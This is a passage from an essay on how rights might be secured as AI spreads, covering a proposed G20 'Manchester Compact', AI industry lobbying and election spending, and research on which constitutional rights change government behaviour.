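Both precedents also show that this route is slow. The covenants took effect 28 years after the Universal Declaration. On the same timetable, a declaration on AI adopted in 2027 would become binding in 2055. The Guiding Principles took 13 years to reach EU law, and the EU then cut the directive back before companies had to comply. If AI is likely to reduce people's leverage over their rulers within a decade or two, a declaration alone will probably come too late to help.

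Shany's model for the text is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in 2022. It sets out five rights at an average of 234 words each, with the reasons for each right, what it requires of designers, and real examples. Officials could learn a good deal from such a document, but the *Blueprint* had no legal force and stopped guiding federal policy when the administration changed in 2025.

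Soft law is still a reasonable first step internationally, because the realistic alternative is a weakened treaty or none. But waiting for an international declaration is a poor reason for a country to delay its own legislation, such as a law on automated decisions that its parliament could pass this year.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

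- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Burnham's main concern is AI that improves itself without human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

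The compact would have an advantage over the Council of Europe's convention, because China and India belong to the G20 and have not signed the convention. But it would set duties for governments and developers rather than list rights, and no individual could bring a complaint when those duties were broken. An official could notice if independent checks or incident reports were missing, but the phrase "a force for good" is too vague to check in this way. G20 agreements are usually political promises, so the compact would probably be soft law too.

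Before announcing the plan, Burnham asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what governments should be doing. It would be negligent to write rules on advanced AI without asking the people who build it, but asking them also gives them an early chance, which a welfare claimant does not get, to influence the rules.

### Lobbying and election spending

According to one argument, people who gain from a technology shape the rules on it. A rule that costs an AI company $1 billion may benefit each of 100 million people by $10. The company has a strong reason to fight the rule and the money to do so, while few people would spend an evening defending it for $10. The company also knows more about the technology than the officials do. If it wins, it can spend some of the extra money it makes on influencing the next rule.

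AI companies and their investors have certainly been spending:

- **Elections.** Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the family of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. By early 2026 Meta had put about $65 million into its own groups, largely for state elections.
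- **Lobbying in Washington.** In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying the federal government, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each.
- **Lobbying in Brussels.** The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in 2025 that digital companies spent €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, a third more than in 2023.

When companies disagree about regulation, their spending may partly cancel out. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI safeguards and opposes Leading the Future. But if a rule would burden all of the companies, such as a duty to keep serving a newspaper that criticises its provider, there may be no wealthy company spending in its favour.

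Spending on lobbying does not guarantee success either. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which large technology companies had lobbied for. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry part of what Congress had refused.

A study by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues helps to explain the pattern. They followed 98 issues in Washington around 2000 and found that the side with more money was only slightly more likely to win. On most of the issues, policy did not change. The industry was trying to change the law when it asked Congress to stop the states, and it lost. To stop a new right against companies, it would only have to prevent a change. High thresholds for amending constitutions make that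 easier. Only 34 senators can block an amendment to the US Constitution, and ten state senators can block one in New Hampshire.

### Which written rights change behaviour

Even if campaigners win a right, it may make little difference. Many countries jail critics even though their constitutions protect free speech. The law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg have tested how often written rights work in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016) and *How constitutional rights matter* (2020).

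The obvious method is to compare countries whose constitutions contain a right with countries whose constitutions do not. This can mislead, because a government that already respects free speech may be more likely to write it down. The 2016 study covered six political rights in 186 countries and dealt with the problem in three steps:

1. Use everything in a country's constitution to estimate how strongly the country favours constitutional rights in general.
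2. Match countries that were about equally likely to adopt a particular right, where one had adopted it and the other had not.
3. Compare how well the matched governments respected that right in practice.

The book extended the work to eight rights, and added survey experiments in Turkey and the United States and case studies of Colombia, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and Tunisia. The results divide sharply:

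| Not associated with better practice | Associated with better practice |
|---|---|
| Free speech | Forming unions |
| Ban on torture | Forming political parties |
| Freedom of movement | Freedom of religion |
| Education | |
| Health care | |

*Empirical constitutional studies*, a review of Chilton and Versteeg's book, argues that comparing a few countries is a poor way to establish cause and effect, and that the best approach is to examine as many as possible, as the book does. The book's results are still correlations. A country with strong unions may be more likely both to write union rights into its constitution and to respect them, and the constitution's other clauses may not show how strong the unions are. Finding no association also does not prove that free speech clauses never help, since they may matter in some countries, or only after decades. The study is much better evidence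 that a clause is rarely enough by itself than that it is useless.

### Why organisations make a difference

In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, Chilton and Versteeg start from the idea that writing a right into a constitution seldom changes what a government does. Someone has to impose consequences on the government for violating the right. Most people have little reason to do this alone, because they would bear the effort and danger while everyone shared the benefit.

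Suppose a welfare office's software wrongly takes $200 from each of 50,000 people. Together they have lost $10 million, but a lawsuit would cost $100,000, and no one would spend that to recover $200. If each paid an association $1 a month, it would have $600,000 a year, enough for the lawsuit and for someone to monitor the office afterward.

Unions, parties and churches already have members, money and leaders whose positions depend on the organisation surviving. A government that attacks the right to unionise therefore faces organisations that can fight back. Everyone holds the right to free speech, so no single organisation has the same reason to defend it.

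Organisations can also fail to restrain power. Tunisia's main union federation helped bring down a dictator in 2011 and settle a political crisis in 2013, but it could not stop President Kais Saied from suspending parliament in 2021. Small, unpopular groups are much easier to suppress than large ones. Russia's constitution protects freedom of religion, but its Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses in 2017.

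An individual right can also work if an organisation takes it up. The right to health care is one of the five that Chilton and Versteeg found ineffective on average, but the Treatment Action Campaign used it to get nevirapine to pregnant women in South Africa.

### Finding defenders for the proposed rights

Most of the proposed rights belong to individuals, so on this evidence they would probably do little unless someone organised to defend them.

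| Proposed right | Likely defenders now | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy at work | Unions, where they exist | Require employers to agree any use of headsets with workers' representatives |
| An explanation of automated decisions | Few, because the people affected do not know one another | Publish which systems are in use, and let associations complain for a whole group |
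| A human decision on benefits | Legal aid and claimants' groups, often short of money | Fund them from a budget that the welfare office does not control |
| Freedom from hidden political persuasion | Parties that the persuasion harms | Let parties and independent testers examine AI assistants |
| A right to compute | Data centre companies and their trade associations | Limit it to individuals |

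The right to compute is the most likely to work as written, because wealthy companies would sue to enforce it. This is another reason to write it narrowly.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already lets a person ask a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer whose complaint brought down the EU's data-sharing agreement with the United States, runs a group called noyb that brings such cases. A law on automated decisions could go further and let approved groups act without first finding a victim, since many victims do not know that software was involved.

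Organisations also need protection. If AI does much of their members' work, unions will lose some of the power that strikes give them, although they will still have votes, lawyers and money. Cheap surveillance could weaken unions sooner by making people afraid to join. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its list of members, because members had already lost jobs and been threatened with violence when their membership became known. Today a state could try to build such a list by buying the phone locations of everyone who came to a meeting.
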